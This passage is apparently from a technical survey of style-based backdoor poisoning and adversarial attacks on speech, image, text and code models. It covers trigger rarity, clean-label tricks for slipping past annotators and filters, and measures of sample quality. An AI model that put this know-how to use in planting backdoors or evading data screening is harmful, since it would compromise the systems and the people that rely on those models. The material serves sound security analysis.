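# Style Strength and Sample Quality in Poisoning and Adversarial Attacks

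## How style becomes a tool of attack

A machine-learning model learns from examples, so someone who can tamper with those examples, or with the inputs the finished model receives, has some control over what it does. Many of the best-known attacks of this sort add something to a sample, such as a sticker on a road sign, a beep in a recording or an out-of-place word in a sentence. Restyling attacks instead change how the whole sample is presented while trying to preserve what it says or shows. The attacker might change a recording's timbre (the quality that makes two voices on the same note sound different), reword a sentence or shift the colours of a photograph. A stronger change is usually easier for a model to pick up, but at some point speech becomes hard to follow, text loses its meaning or a picture looks edited.

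Spoken commands are a convenient running example because *Speech Commands* (Warden, 2018) documents how a real dataset of them was built. People, mostly volunteers, used a web page to record single words such as "yes", "stop" and "left" through phone or laptop microphones, wherever they happened to be. The dataset contains 105,829 clips of 35 words from 2,618 speakers. A recogniser trained on such a collection receives one-second clips, each paired with a label giving the word the clip should contain.

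### Poisoning, backdoors and adversarial examples

A malicious contributor can poison the training data, which means altering it so that the trained model misbehaves. Uploading junk is usually easy to detect, because a speech recogniser that gets everyone's words wrong fails its tests. A backdoor, which attackers usually plant by poisoning, is harder to find because the model misbehaves only when the input contains a feature the attacker chose, called the trigger. For example, the recogniser labels a clip of "stop" correctly unless the trigger is present, and then it outputs "yes".

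Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) gave the idea its standard form in *BadNets*. They trained a classifier for US road signs that mistook stop signs bearing a particular sticker for speed-limit signs, but lost less than 1% of its accuracy on ordinary images. The small loss matters as much as the sticker because, in their account, the victim tests the model on held-out data and rejects it if accuracy falls below a set target. Every backdoor must therefore keep accuracy on clean inputs, meaning the share of unaltered samples that the poisoned model still gets right, above that target.

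An attacker can create an adversarial example without access to the training data, by altering an input at the time of use so that an unpoisoned model errs. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, likewise assigns poisoning to the training stage and adversarial examples to deployment in its taxonomy of attacks. Gu and colleagues call adversarial examples "bugs in non-malicious models", whereas an attacker inserts a backdoor into the model.

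The usual formal definition of an adversarial example fits restyling badly, because the size of a numerical change is a poor measure of whether people will mind it. *Investigating Vulnerabilities and Defenses Against Audio-Visual Attacks* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) defines an adversarial example as the original plus a perturbation whose size stays under a fixed limit, small enough that a listener cannot tell the two apart. Doubling the volume of a spoken clip changes nearly every number in the file by a large amount but leaves the words clear.

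### Something the sample is

Koffas, Pajola and colleagues (2022), in *Going in Style*, put the difference between the two kinds of trigger into a pair of formulas. Let x be a clean sample. A fixed trigger is a constant pattern ε, and the poisoned sample is

x + ε.

A style trigger is a style that a poisoned model has learned to associate with an output of the attacker's choosing. To apply it the attacker needs a function S that re-renders the whole sample, and the poisoned sample is

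S(x).

In their words, the trigger is then something the sample *is* rather than something it *has*. Their examples of such global properties are an image's exposure, a text's complexity and a sound's pitch.

The practical consequence shows up on subtracting the original from the poisoned version. With a faint tone as ε, the remainder is the same tone for every clip, and a defender who finds it once can search for it everywhere. Now take a chorus effect, one of those that Koffas and colleagues used. In its simple form it adds a delayed copy of the clip to the clip itself:

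S(x)(t) = x(t) + α · x(t − d),

where t is time, d the delay and α the loudness of the copy. The remainder is α · x(t − d), which is the original clip again, late and rescaled. For "stop" the trace sounds like "stop", for "left" like "left". No snippet of sound recurs across the poisoned clips.

The rule stays constant, with the same d and α each time. The model learns this regularity, and in principle a defender could too, though a search for a repeated waveform will miss it. In the formula, α also sets the trigger strength, which is how far restyling moves a sample from its original. When α is zero, the sample is unchanged, and when it is high, the copy drowns out the speaker. Other attacks have no such parameter, so the attacker sets the strength by choosing the style.

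The line between the two formulas is not always sharp. *Towards Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against Speech Recognition via Elements of Sound* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) raises the pitch of an entire clip and then hides a short high-pitched signal at its loudest moment, so its trigger is partly a style and partly an addition. *You Are the Trigger* (Krčo, Dodd and colleagues, 2026) is a nearly pure case of "something the sample is", because its trigger is one person's natural voice and the attacker restyles nothing at the time of use. Once the model is compromised, ordinary speech from that person sets off the backdoor in an average of 90.2% of held-out clips for one speech recogniser (with wide variation between training runs) and 97.0% for another. Clips from other speakers in the same collection set it off in 1.7% and 0% of cases, respectively. This attacker fine-tunes the model directly,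 which takes much more control than contributing clips does.

### Why the style has to be rare

According to Koffas and colleagues, a style backdoor requires only that the model can recognise the style and that training can tie that style to one label.

They treat the first as more or less settled. For images, they cite earlier work by Geirhos and colleagues, in which classifiers relied more on texture than on shape. For example, they classified a picture with the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant as "elephant". They cite similar evidence for speech.

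Style triggers differ from stickers on the second condition. A sticker of the attacker's own design does not occur in clean data, so no clean example contradicts its link to one label. A style, however, may already be common in clean data. Koffas and colleagues note that high exposure in photographs and low-frequency tones in audio might occur in many clean classes, so they chose effects that were unlikely to be in their training data.

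Even a small share of honest clips in the attacker's style can weaken the link between that style and the attacker's label. In a hypothetical training set, 1% of the clips are the attacker's, restyled and all labelled "yes", and another 3% are honest clips of other words that happen to have the same style. Only a quarter of the clips in that style are then labelled "yes", so treating the style as a sign of "yes" would help the model little in training. If those honest clips made up only 0.1% of the set, about 91% of the clips in that style would be labelled "yes".

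A common style hurts the attacker after training as well. *Rethinking Molecular Graph Backdoors under Chemistry-aware Admission* (2026), a paper on classifiers of chemical structures, contains a short proof that carries over to any classifier. Imagine an idealised backdoor that always outputs the target label y\* when the trigger is present and otherwise behaves exactly like the clean model. Then

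error on clean data (backdoored) ≤ error on clean data (original) + Pr[trigger present and y ≠ y\*],

where y is the true label. The backdoor can only do extra harm on clean samples that contain the trigger by accident and belong to another class. If 3% of the clips that users speak are other words in the trigger style, the attacker risks up to three percentage points of accuracy, perhaps enough for someone to investigate. These accidents are false activations: the backdoor fires on an ordinary input that happens to resemble the trigger style. Cai and colleagues met the problem when they tried to plant several voice triggers in one model. Voices that resembled each other were harder to learn as separate triggers and could set off the wrong one, so they picked voices that lay far apart.

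All this pushes the attacker towards unusual styles, which people notice. Warden's contributors recorded on cheap microphones in whatever room they were in, so a slightly muffled or boxy "yes" is common in that collection. It attracts no attention, but it also makes a poor trigger. A "yes" through a heavy guitar effect makes a good trigger because nobody records like that. Turning up an effect is one way to make a style rarer, since every tiled bathroom has a faint echo but hardly any place has a huge one.

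Ye, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models*, state that a trigger in program code must look plausible to a reviewer and yet have low natural prevalence. Their attack replaces a common construction with an equivalent that programmers seldom use, which a reviewer may read as a colleague's odd habit. The speaker-activated backdoor meets both requirements in another way, since one person's voice is rare in a dataset but sounds ordinary to listeners. Rarity in data and oddness to people often occur together, but they are separate properties, and an attacker looks for triggers that are rare without seeming odd. The molecular paper makes the converse point that rarity alone does not guarantee stealth.

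### What a check of the labels catches

Two numbers describe a backdoor attack in nearly every paper. The poisoning rate is the share of training samples that the attacker has altered. The success rate is the share of attacked inputs that produce the result the attacker wants, and Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, define it for backdoors as

Pr[ f(T(x)) = y\* | y ≠ y\* ],

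with f the trained model and T the function that applies the trigger. The condition after the bar leaves out samples that belonged to the target class from the start. Without it, a perfectly accurate recogniser of 30 equally common words would show a success rate of about 3% for a trigger that does nothing, simply because one clip in thirty really says "yes".

The attacker also has to decide whether to falsify labels. In dirty-label poisoning, the attacker restyles a clip of "stop" and labels it "yes". In clean-label poisoning, the attacker restyles only clips of "yes" and leaves their labels correct.

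Warden's quality control shows why the first is riskier. After automatic filters removed clips that were too short or too quiet, one paid worker listened to each remaining clip and typed the word. If the answer did not match the label, the clip was removed. A restyled "stop" labelled "yes" fails this check as long as the worker can still hear "stop", while a restyled "yes" with the same label passes. *Common Voice* (Ardila, Branson and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar check for Mozilla's large collection of read sentences, in which up to three volunteers hear a clip and two votes decide whether it matches its transcript. Volunteers can also report a clip as problematic, but the vote concerns the words.

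A label check in effect tests whether a sample is intelligible. A sample in a strange style passes only if it can still be understood, which loosely limits how strong a clean-label trigger can be.

For images, Turner and colleagues measured how well a sanity check finds false labels. They poisoned 100 of 50,000 training images, trained a separate classifier on 1,024 clean ones, and used it to rank the whole set by how badly each image fitted its label. The 300 worst fits included about 20 of the poisoned images, whereas a random draw of 300 would be expected to contain fewer than one. A defender who inspected only those 300 would have found the attack but left about 80 poisoned images in the training set.

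Attacks succeed less often when the poisoned samples are correctly labelled. A model can learn to classify a clip of "yes" labelled "yes" from the speech alone, so it can ignore the trigger. When Turner and colleagues restricted an ordinary fixed-patch attack to correctly labelled images, the success rate passed 50% for only one class, even at 25% poisoning. They then slightly degraded the poisoned images to make them harder to classify, so that the model would rely on the trigger.

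Poisoned clips are also much more concentrated in the target class than in the dataset as a whole. Poisoning 1% of Warden's collection takes about 1,060 clips. A clean-label attacker has to take them all from the 4,044 clips of "yes", which means altering roughly a quarter of that class. A dirty-label attacker's falsely labelled clips also end up under "yes", where they would make up about a fifth of the clips. Anyone who played twenty "yes" clips in a row, listening for oddness rather than for the word, would probably hear several poisoned ones.

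### What the attacker wants, and who might notice

The attacker wants a high success rate, few altered samples, preserved content, and low noticeability. The model must also stay accurate on clean inputs for the attack to get in at all. More strength helps with the first two aims and generally harms the rest. *Imperceptible Rhythm Backdoor Attacks* (2024) describes this tradeoff for added sounds, where a louder trigger raises the success rate but is harder to conceal.

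Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023) warn in *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures in Natural Language Processing Models* that large differences between clean and poisoned text can shift the meaning and make an attack look more effective than it is. If restyling turns a hostile review into a mild one, for example, a model that labels it "positive" may have classified it correctly.

"Sample quality" covers three things that can fail separately. Fidelity is closeness to the original, intelligibility is whether the content still comes across, and naturalness is whether the sample sounds or looks like something a person would produce. Noticeability is a separate property, which is how likely a person is to notice that the sample is altered or odd. A clip in another speaker's clean voice has low fidelity but may go unnoticed. A crackling telephone recording is poor on all three measures of quality,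 yet it is a familiar kind of sound.

Whether a change in style is noticed also depends on who or what checks the sample. A data annotator sees or hears it before training, with its label but normally without the original for comparison, and is there to check the words. A listener or reader encounters it at the time of use and may know how the speaker ought to sound. An automatic filter can inspect every sample, which Cheng and colleagues consider impractical for people, but it detects only what it measures. Warden's filters measured file size and loudness, so a distorted "yes" at normal volume would have passed both.

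Turner and colleagues observe that if nobody monitors the deployed model's inputs, an attacker can use a faint trigger in the training data and the full-strength version later. The annotator then sees only the mild samples, because the strong ones go straight to the model.

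## Why changing a sample's style damages it

Restyling damages a sample in two ways, and an attacker who lowers the trigger strength reduces only the first. First, the further the style moves from the original, the more of the content tends to be lost. Second, many restyling tools use an encoder, a network that turns the sample into a set of internal numbers, and then rebuild the sample with a decoder. This adds a fixed amount of damage, because the rebuilt sample differs from the original even when the style is left unchanged.

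Write x for the original, E and D for the encoder and decoder, and S_α(x) for the sample restyled at strength α. The route to the poisoned sample then has two legs:

x → D(E(x)) → S_α(x).

Rebuilding the sample does a fixed amount of damage, while the damage from the style itself grows with the style's strength. The two don't necessarily add up, since a heavy style can hide small rebuilding errors. A neural voice converter causes rebuilding damage at every setting, but a simple delay effect causes none, because it returns the original file when the copy's loudness is set to zero.

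Both problems arise because style and content overlap. A tool that stored them separately could change the style without altering the content. Real tools allow the style to change by encoding the content less precisely, and the less precise the encoding, the less detail the decoder can restore.

### Two errors that pull apart

The growing damage is easiest to see in a method for making art. In *Image Style Transfer Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2016) used a network trained to recognise objects to render photographs in the style of chosen paintings. Each layer of the network contains filters, and each filter produces a map of how strongly it responds at every position in the picture.

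The algorithm usually starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels until two errors are small together. The content error compares filter responses position by position:

L_content = ½ Σ (F_ij − P_ij)²,

where F_ij is the response of filter i at position j in the new picture and P_ij is the same response in the photograph. The style error leaves position out. It uses a Gram matrix, a table of how strongly each pair of filters responds together, summed over all positions k:

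G_ij = Σ_k F_ik F_jk.

L_style is the squared difference between the new picture's Gram matrix and the painting's, scaled for each layer's size and averaged over five layers.

Suppose one filter responds to vertical strokes and another to red, and a picture has three positions. A red vertical stroke on the left gives a response of (1, 0, 0) from both filters, so the Gram entry for the pair is 1. If the stroke is on the right, both responses are (0, 0, 1) and the entry is still 1. If a grey stroke is on the left and a red patch is on the right, the responses are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1), so the entry is 0. The Gram matrix therefore records that the strokes are red, but not where they are.

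A description of style that ignores arrangement captures a painter's manner reasonably well but a shop sign very badly. The letters E and F contain much the same strokes, and a word depends on the order of its letters. Only the content error penalises changes to the arrangement, and most published examples compute it at a layer where the network has already halved the resolution three times. Neighbouring positions in that layer are eight pixels apart, so a letter ten pixels high spans one or two of them.

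The algorithm minimises a weighted sum:

L_total = α L_content + β L_style.

Here α is the weight on content, so a *higher* α means a weaker style. The sum guarantees a trade-off. Let λ be the ratio β/α, raise it to λ′, and let x and x′ be the best pictures at the two settings. Since each is the best at its own setting,

L_content(x) + λ L_style(x) ≤ L_content(x′) + λ L_style(x′),

L_content(x′) + λ′ L_style(x′) ≤ L_content(x) + λ′ L_style(x).

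Adding the two lines gives (λ′ − λ)(L_style(x′) − L_style(x)) ≤ 0, so the style error cannot have gone up. Substituting this into the first line shows that the content error cannot have gone down. It could stay the same if one picture matched both the content and the style perfectly, but Gatys and colleagues note that such a picture usually does not exist. The proof assumes that the algorithm finds the true minimum, which a step-by-step search may not do. The content error also only approximates how much content a person would find missing.

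Their examples cover a thousandfold range of α/β. At 10⁻⁴ the result is a texture in the painting's style with hardly anything left of the photograph, and at 10⁻¹ the photograph is clear and the style is weak. Most of the pictures they present as successes use values between 5 × 10⁻⁴ and 5 × 10⁻³. These are judgements by eye on a few images, and they concede that their test of success (the image looks like the painting but shows the photograph's scene) is neither precise nor universally agreed.

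With the same weights, measuring the content error at an early layer kept much of the photograph's fine structure, but the painting's texture looked laid over it. Using a later layer merged the two properly by changing the photograph's edges and colours to suit the painting. An attacker who wants a convincing style therefore has to let the algorithm change the sample's edges.

Style can also add content. Gatys and colleagues point out that nobody can render a picture in the style of van Gogh's *Starry Night* without adding shapes that resemble stars. They doubt that style and content can be separated completely, because "style" may include favourite shapes, composition and even the choice of subject. When they gave a daytime photograph of London the look of a photograph of New York at night, the colours and lighting transferred fairly well, but the result lost some of its photorealism. The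 method also leaves a faint noise that resembles the network's filters and is more noticeable in photographs than in paintings.

### Adjusting the strength after training

That method took up to an hour per picture. *Arbitrary Style Transfer in Real-time with Adaptive Instance Normalization* (Huang and Belongie, 2017) replaced the search with a single pass through an encoder and a decoder. In the paper's timings, a 512-pixel picture took about 47 seconds with the older method and 0.065 seconds with the new one, not counting the time to encode the style image. At those speeds, restyling a thousand pictures for a poisoning attack would take about 13 hours with the older method and about a minute with the new one.

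Their shortcut treats style as two numbers per filter, the mean μ of its responses across the picture and their standard deviation σ. Adaptive instance normalisation removes the photograph's two numbers and puts in the painting's:

AdaIN(x, y) = σ(y) · (x − μ(x)) / σ(x) + μ(y),

where x holds one filter's responses to the photograph and y its responses to the painting. A decoder g then turns the adjusted responses into a picture. To set the strength, the user mixes the adjusted responses with the original ones:

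T(c, s, α) = g( (1 − α) f(c) + α AdaIN(f(c), f(s)) ),

where f is the encoder, c the photograph and s the painting. This α runs the other way from the one in the weighted sum, so 0 asks for no style and 1 for all of it.

Changing a photograph's style can make a lone detail stand out less. Suppose a filter responds to a small sign on a blank wall with values (0, 0, 0, 8) at four positions, which have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of about 3.46. In the painting, the same filter responds fairly evenly everywhere, with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1. At full strength, the photograph's values become roughly (4.4, 4.4, 4.4, 6.7), so the response to the sign is only about one and a half times as strong as the response to the wall. At α = 0.5, the values are about (2.2, 2.2, 2.2, 7.4), and the response to the sign is still more than three times as strong.

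The pattern survives in the sense that the fourth value is still the highest, but it may be hard to see in the decoder's output. Huang and Belongie give the example of a filter that responds to a certain kind of brushstroke. If its average response is high, the output has those brushstrokes throughout, on the sign as well as the wall. If the painting's responses varied more than the photograph's, the sign would gain contrast instead, so the damage depends on the particular pair of images as well as on α.

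Content can also leak in from the style image. When Huang and Belongie tried a simpler network that placed the two sets of responses side by side and left the decoder to combine them, the outlines of objects in the style image appeared in the output, even though the style error was low.

At α = 0 the formula reduces to g(f(c)), which is the D(E(x)) in the fixed part of the damage. The paper says only that the network then "tries to faithfully reconstruct the content image". The network probably does not fully succeed. During training, the content error compares the encoder's responses to the output with the responses that went into the decoder. It does not compare pixels, so training does not reward the decoder for restoring details that the encoder ignores.

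### The round trip without any style

Newer image generators and editors have the same weak point. Most of them work on a compressed version of the picture, called a latent, which a decoder then expands. The encoder and decoder together are called a visual tokenizer. In *TokBench*, Wu, Luo and colleagues (2025) measured how much damage compressing and expanding an image does without any editing. They collected 6,000 images containing 76,126 legible words, along with 17,700 faces, and passed the images through various tokenizers. A word counted as correct only if a text-reading program read it exactly, including capitals. Since they had kept only words that the program could read in the originals, nearly every error had to come from the reconstruction.

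Wu and colleagues found that modern tokenizers still reproduce fine detail poorly, especially at small sizes. *VTBench* (2025) reports blurred lines, broken shapes and bleeding colours in patterned images. The damage is worse for tokenizers that assign each image patch one of a limited set of codes than for those that keep continuous values. A generator cannot draw detail that its decoder cannot produce, so Wu and colleagues treat this loss as setting an upper limit on the quality of the system's output.

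When an image editor works in latent space, even a slight colour change can garble small text, such as the print on a bottle. An attacker who replaces a single object can undo such damage elsewhere in the image by pasting back the original pixels, but this doesn't work for restyling, which changes the whole image.

The fixed loss from reconstruction is shrinking. *InsightTok* (2026) reports better reconstruction of text and faces than earlier tokenizers that use a limited set of codes. *RoAR-VAE* (Yue, Wei and colleagues, 2026) raised accuracy on small text by 16.93 percentage points over the tokenizer of FLUX.1, a widely used image generator. Its average pixel error corresponds to roughly 6 brightness levels out of 255, against about 7 for FLUX.1. Pixel error improved much less than text accuracy, presumably because small letters occupy so few of the pixels.

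Pixel error has not shrunk faster because builders of image generators also want latents that a generator can learn easily. Yue and colleagues explain that a latent which retains more visual detail can be harder to learn. In their comparison, VA-VAE, a tokenizer whose latents follow the features of an object-recognition network, had a pixel error of about 12 levels, yet the generator trained on it averaged 61.67 across three tests, compared with 52.90 for the one trained on FLUX.1's more faithful latents. Their own tokenizer has a lower pixel error than either, and the generator trained on it scores higher, so the two goals don't always conflict. However, they trained the tokenizer on ImageNet and measured its pixel error on held-out ImageNet pictures, which may make the error slightly lower than it would be on other pictures.

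### What audio effects do to a word

Ordinary audio effects involve no encoder, so nearly all the damage they do grows with the strength of the effect. How quickly it grows depends on which cues the effect disturbs. The word "stop", for example, begins with a hiss, mostly at high frequencies. A brief silence follows while the tongue blocks the air, then a short burst for the "t". The vowel is a buzz from the vocal cords, which the throat and mouth shape by strengthening certain frequencies, called formants, that differ from vowel to vowel. At the end the lips close for the "p", which may be barely audible.

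A pitch shift of n semitones multiplies frequencies by

2^(n/12),

so that twelve semitones double them. Koffas and colleagues, who used guitar effects as triggers, print e^(n/12) instead. For the ten-semitone shift in their experiments the correct factor is 1.78 and the printed one 2.30, which would be more than fourteen semitones. This is probably a slip in the paper and not in the attack, because the software they used, Spotify's Pedalboard library, takes the number of semitones directly.

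A factor of 1.78 is still a large shift for speech. Unless the pitch shifter corrects for it, the formants rise with the pitch. The vowel in a man's "yes" has its lowest two formants near 550 and 1,800 Hz, and the shift moves them to about 980 and 3,200 Hz, higher than in a typical child's voice. The "s" is damaged more. The clips in Warden's collection have 16,000 samples per second, as *Imperceptible Rhythm Backdoor Attacks* notes, and a recording at that rate cannot hold frequencies above 8,000 Hz. The shifted clip therefore loses everything that was originally above roughly 4,500 Hz, including much of the "s".

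Distortion acts on loudness. It amplifies the wave and then passes it through a curve, the hyperbolic tangent or tanh, that leaves small values almost alone and flattens large ones towards 1. The order matters. Koffas and colleagues print the formula as β · tanh(S), with the gain β outside the curve, whereas Pedalboard's documentation puts it inside, as tanh(β · S). With a gain of 30 decibels, which multiplies amplitude by 31.6, the printed version would turn inputs of 0.01 and 0.5 into about 0.32 and 14.6. That is almost the same 50:1 range, only much louder. The documented version does this:

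| Gain | Input 0.01 | Input 0.1 | Input 0.5 | Loudest to quietest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 dB | 0.010 | 0.100 | 0.462 | 46:1 |
| 20 dB | 0.100 | 0.762 | 1.000 | 10:1 |
| 30 dB | 0.306 | 0.996 | 1.000 | 3:1 |

In a recording of the word "stop", the vowel might peak at 0.5, a weak consonant at 0.1 and the hiss of the room during the silent gap at 0.01. At 30 decibels, the consonant is as loud as the vowel and the gap is nearly a third as loud. Flattening the peaks also adds overtones that the speaker never produced. Speech survives this better than the table suggests, because the curve doesn't change when the wave crosses zero, and the timing of those crossings carries a good deal of information about the wave's frequencies. The damage also varies between clips at the same setting. Silences would stay quiet in a studio recording with hiss at 0.0001, but not in a clip that one of Warden's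 volunteers recorded in a noisy kitchen.

Chorus is more complicated. Adding a delayed copy of a sound strengthens frequencies where the copy arrives in step with the original and weakens those where it arrives out of step. With a delay of 10 milliseconds, the weakened frequencies are 50, 150, 250 Hz and so on. If the copy's loudness relative to the original is α, the gain varies across frequencies between 1 + α and |1 − α|, so the two sounds cancel completely at some frequencies when α = 1. As α rises above 1, this ripple in the gain gets shallower, because the listener mostly hears one loud copy arriving slightly late. Koffas and colleagues list amplitudes of 0.25 and 5 in different styles. By their formula, these give ripples of only about 4.4 and 3.5 decibels, although both change the waveform. The formula omits part of the effect, because a real chorus also varies the delay, which makes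 the pitch waver.

Reverberation imitates the reflections in a room. Pedalboard's version feeds the sound through eight parallel filters that each repeat it after a delay, then through four more in a row that blur the repeats into a smooth tail. The tail fills gaps and covers quieter sounds, and a longer tail covers more. In "stop", it extends the hiss of the "s" into the silence before the "t", and in "left", it extends the loud vowel over the two quieter consonants that follow.

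A high-pass filter like the one Koffas and colleagues used removes the low frequencies, which thins the voice but leaves most of the hisses and bursts of consonants in place. Their phaser adds a copy of the sound whose filtered frequencies drift over time. At modest strength, either effect sounds like a poor loudspeaker, and people are used to understanding words through those.

Combined effects can do more damage than each would alone, and their order matters. Applying distortion after reverberation would raise the reverberation's faint tail towards the level of the voice. Koffas and colleagues used both effects in only one style and put reverberation last, which avoids this. Listeners recognised the fewest words in another of the six styles, which applied pitch shift, distortion and chorus in that order.

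### Taking a voice apart

Neural converters can make changes that guitar effects cannot, such as giving one speaker another's melody and pace. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, Jin, Shen and colleagues (2024) used SpeechSplit2.0, which divides speech into separate codes for content (the sounds that make up the words), pitch, rhythm and timbre. To restyle a clip, they kept its content and timbre codes, took the pitch and rhythm codes from another recording, and passed all four to a decoder.

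The division depends on limiting how much information each encoder can carry. If the content code is too large, it retains some of the original style and the conversion sounds incomplete. The words become unclear if the code is too small. Earlier versions needed laborious tuning to find the right size, and SpeechSplit2.0 reduces this tuning by preprocessing the signal.

An experiment by Jin and colleagues shows how incomplete the separation of style from content is. They replaced the pitch code, the rhythm code or both with random values and left the content code alone. A random pitch code changed the tone noticeably but left the speech understandable, while a random rhythm code made it impossible for people to make out the words. This makes sense because a word is a series of sounds with durations, and the system deliberately takes the durations out of the content code and treats them as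 style.

The decoder outputs a spectrogram, a chart of how much energy the sound has at each frequency in each short slice of time. A vocoder, which in modern systems is a neural network, turns the chart into sound. With the settings in *Imperceptible Rhythm Backdoor Attacks*, each slice holds 80 numbers and the slices are 16 milliseconds apart, so a one-second clip is reduced from 16,000 numbers to about 5,000. The chart also omits phase, which is where each wave stands in its cycle. The vocoder fills in a plausible version of what is missing, so the result can sound natural without matching the original. This damage occurs even if the attacker doesn't edit the chart.

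That paper's own trigger, a change of pace, then adds damage that grows with the size of the change. To stretch a word, the attack duplicates slices of the chart, and to halve its length, it merges neighbouring slices in pairs, weighted 0.4 and 0.6. The burst of a "t" may last only 10 or 20 milliseconds. After merging, a burst that showed up in one slice keeps about half its strength, and after stretching, it lasts twice as long and starts to resemble a hiss. The paper describes the change as "without loss", which cannot be true of shortening, though many listeners may not notice the loss.

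Measuring the converter's damage to speech separately from the damage caused by changing the style would require clips that had gone through the converter with their own codes. Jin and colleagues report that average listener ratings fell from 4.35 for clean speech to 3.50 for converted speech, and they attribute the fall to the style-transfer model. But the converted clips had also taken on someone else's pitch and rhythm, so the fall combines both kinds of damage in unknown proportions.

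### Why rewording changes the meaning

Text style has no adjustable setting like the gain on an audio distortion effect, so an attacker controls its strength mostly by choosing the style. Rewriting most sentences as a formal email changes them less than rewriting them as a Bible verse. Researchers who work on restyling text usually judge a rewrite on style strength, content preservation and fluency, and it is easy to do well on any two of these by giving up the third. Returning the sentence unchanged keeps the content and fluency but adds no style. Replacing it with a stock verse from Genesis gives fluent text in a strong style but loses the content. Adding "thou" and "verily" to the original adds style and keeps the content but makes the sentence sound unnatural.

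Changing a sample's style can change its content because many words carry both. For example, a customer might write "Refund me by Friday or I'll call the police". The language of the King James Bible has no words for refunds, telephones or police, so a rewrite in that style might be "Restore unto me my silver ere the sixth day, lest I deliver thee to the officer". This keeps the threat, but it introduces silver and makes the deadline depend on how the reader counts days. Using the words "refund" and "police" would preserve the meaning but weaken the style.

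Training makes this worse. Matched pairs of sentences, with the same meaning in two styles, are scarce, so many systems have learned from separate collections, such as scripture and tweets, that differ in subject as well as style. A system that learns what makes scripture different from tweets will learn "thou", but it will also learn kings, sheep and sin, because nothing in the data marks these as content rather than style. The system confuses the two, as with the stars in *Starry Night*.

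Older systems also did some damage regardless of style strength, much as the image tokenizers do. Some encoded the whole sentence as a single list of numbers and generated a new sentence from it, and names, figures and negations were easily lost. "Not before Friday" could become "before Friday", which is still fluent. Systems that paraphrased a sentence into neutral wording before adding the style had a similar problem, because anything the paraphrase left out was also missing from the final sentence.

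Large language models have removed most of that fixed damage. They can see the full original as they write, so they can copy a name or an amount exactly, or return the whole sentence unchanged. Their rewrites are usually fluent, and they can follow an instruction to keep particular facts. They also reduce the damage that grows with style strength, because a capable model can often find wording that suits both the style and the meaning where an older system would have dropped a clause. But the model still has to choose a word for "police" when it rewrites a sentence as a Bible verse. Fluency also makes the remaining errors harder to spot, because readers have less reason to check a smooth sentence against the original than a garbled one.

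## How damage and noticeability are measured

Most papers on these attacks report quality as a computed score. Some scores require both the original and the altered sample, some require only the altered sample, and a few require a whole collection of samples. The attacker always has the original, but someone screening training data usually doesn't, so a paper's evidence of stealth may rest on a comparison that person can't make.

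### A clip that sounds the same and scores −6

The signal-to-noise ratio treats every difference between two clips as noise. With x for the original and x′ for the altered clip,

SNR = 10 log₁₀ ( Σ x² / Σ (x′ − x)² ) decibels,

where the sums run over all the numbers in the file. Hiss with a thousandth of the speech's energy gives 30 dB. For hiss the score is a fair guide to damage, since louder hiss makes speech harder to follow.

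Now flip the clip's polarity by changing the sign of every number. The loudspeaker moves in where it would have moved out, and the clip sounds the same. But x′ = −x, so the difference is −2x and

SNR = 10 log₁₀ ( Σ x² / 4 Σ x² ) = 10 log₁₀ (1/4) ≈ −6 dB.

Hiss with that score would have four times the energy of the speech and drown out many of the words. Doubling the volume gives 0 dB. Starting the clip a few hundredths of a second late gives roughly −3 dB, because the late copy matches the original about as poorly as an unrelated sound of equal energy would.

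Auditory masking keeps listeners from hearing a sound that someone has added to a clip, whereas flipping a clip adds no new sound. The inner ear sorts sound by frequency, and a loud sound swamps the ear's response to a quieter one close to it in pitch. Low sounds mask higher ones better than the reverse, and the effect outlasts the loud sound by about a tenth of a second. MP3 compression relies on masking to hide its own errors, and Cai and colleagues used it to hide a short high-pitched signal at a clip's loudest moment.

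The ratio does not depend on where the added sound falls. A faint tone added to a recording of "stop" might be inaudible during the vowel but obvious in the silence before the "t", and the ratio would be the same in both cases.

### Other measures for sound

PESQ (perceptual evaluation of speech quality), a standard from the telephone industry, reflects human hearing more closely. It lines up the two clips in time, estimates how loud each would seem at every pitch and moment, and turns the differences into a score from about −0.5 to 4.5. Flipped polarity no longer affects the score, and masked noise affects it less. But PESQ still measures quality by comparison with the original, so a clean recording in a different voice gets a lower score.

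Published PESQ scores need careful interpretation. *Imperceptible Rhythm Backdoor Attacks* reports 2.43 for clean speech, although a clip compared with itself should score near the top of the scale. Its clean clips also match their own speaker only 99.2% of the time, when such a comparison should always match. The paper probably compared the clips with other recordings, so the triggers' scores of 1.04 to 2.37 are hard to read as a measure of damage.

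For the speaker match, a network reduces each clip to a list of numbers, and two clips count as the same person if their lists are similar enough. This measures only the voice. A poor match is also weak evidence that an annotator would notice the change during labelling, because an annotator who has never heard the speaker has nothing to compare the clip with.

Word error rate measures intelligibility:

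WER = (S + D + I) / N,

where S, D and I count the words that a transcript gets wrong, leaves out or adds, and N is the number of words actually spoken. A speech recogniser usually writes the transcript, so the result depends on how closely its mistakes resemble a person's. For adversarial examples the measure is close to useless as a test of intelligibility, because the attacker built the clip to make a recogniser err. A high rate may only show that the attack worked.

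The mean opinion score is the average of listeners' ratings on a scale from 1 to 5, and Jin and colleagues used it for their converted speech. Listening tests are slow and expensive, so researchers train networks to predict the ratings. NISQA, a common choice, predicts an overall score from a clip without comparing it to the original. It also predicts separate scores for noisiness, coloration (an unnatural tone, such as boxiness), discontinuity and loudness. It doesn't measure whether the words or the speaker have changed.

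A voice converter can clean up a recording while restyling it. *Fake the Real* (Ye, Mao and colleagues, 2023) used conversion into a chosen voice as a trigger. The poisoned clips scored well on NISQA, which the paper attributes to the converter improving the sound. A filter that removes poor recordings would therefore keep such clips. In a collection recorded in kitchens and offices, unusually clean audio might even be a sign of poisoning.

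### Measures for images

Work on adversarial images has mostly used Lp distance:

‖x′ − x‖ₚ = ( Σ |x′ᵢ − xᵢ|ᵖ )^(1/p).

L2 is ordinary straight-line distance, L∞ is the largest change to any single value, and L0 is the number of values that changed. None of them depends on where in the picture the changes fall.

SSIM, the structural similarity index, does so to some extent. It slides a small window over both pictures and multiplies three comparisons at each position:

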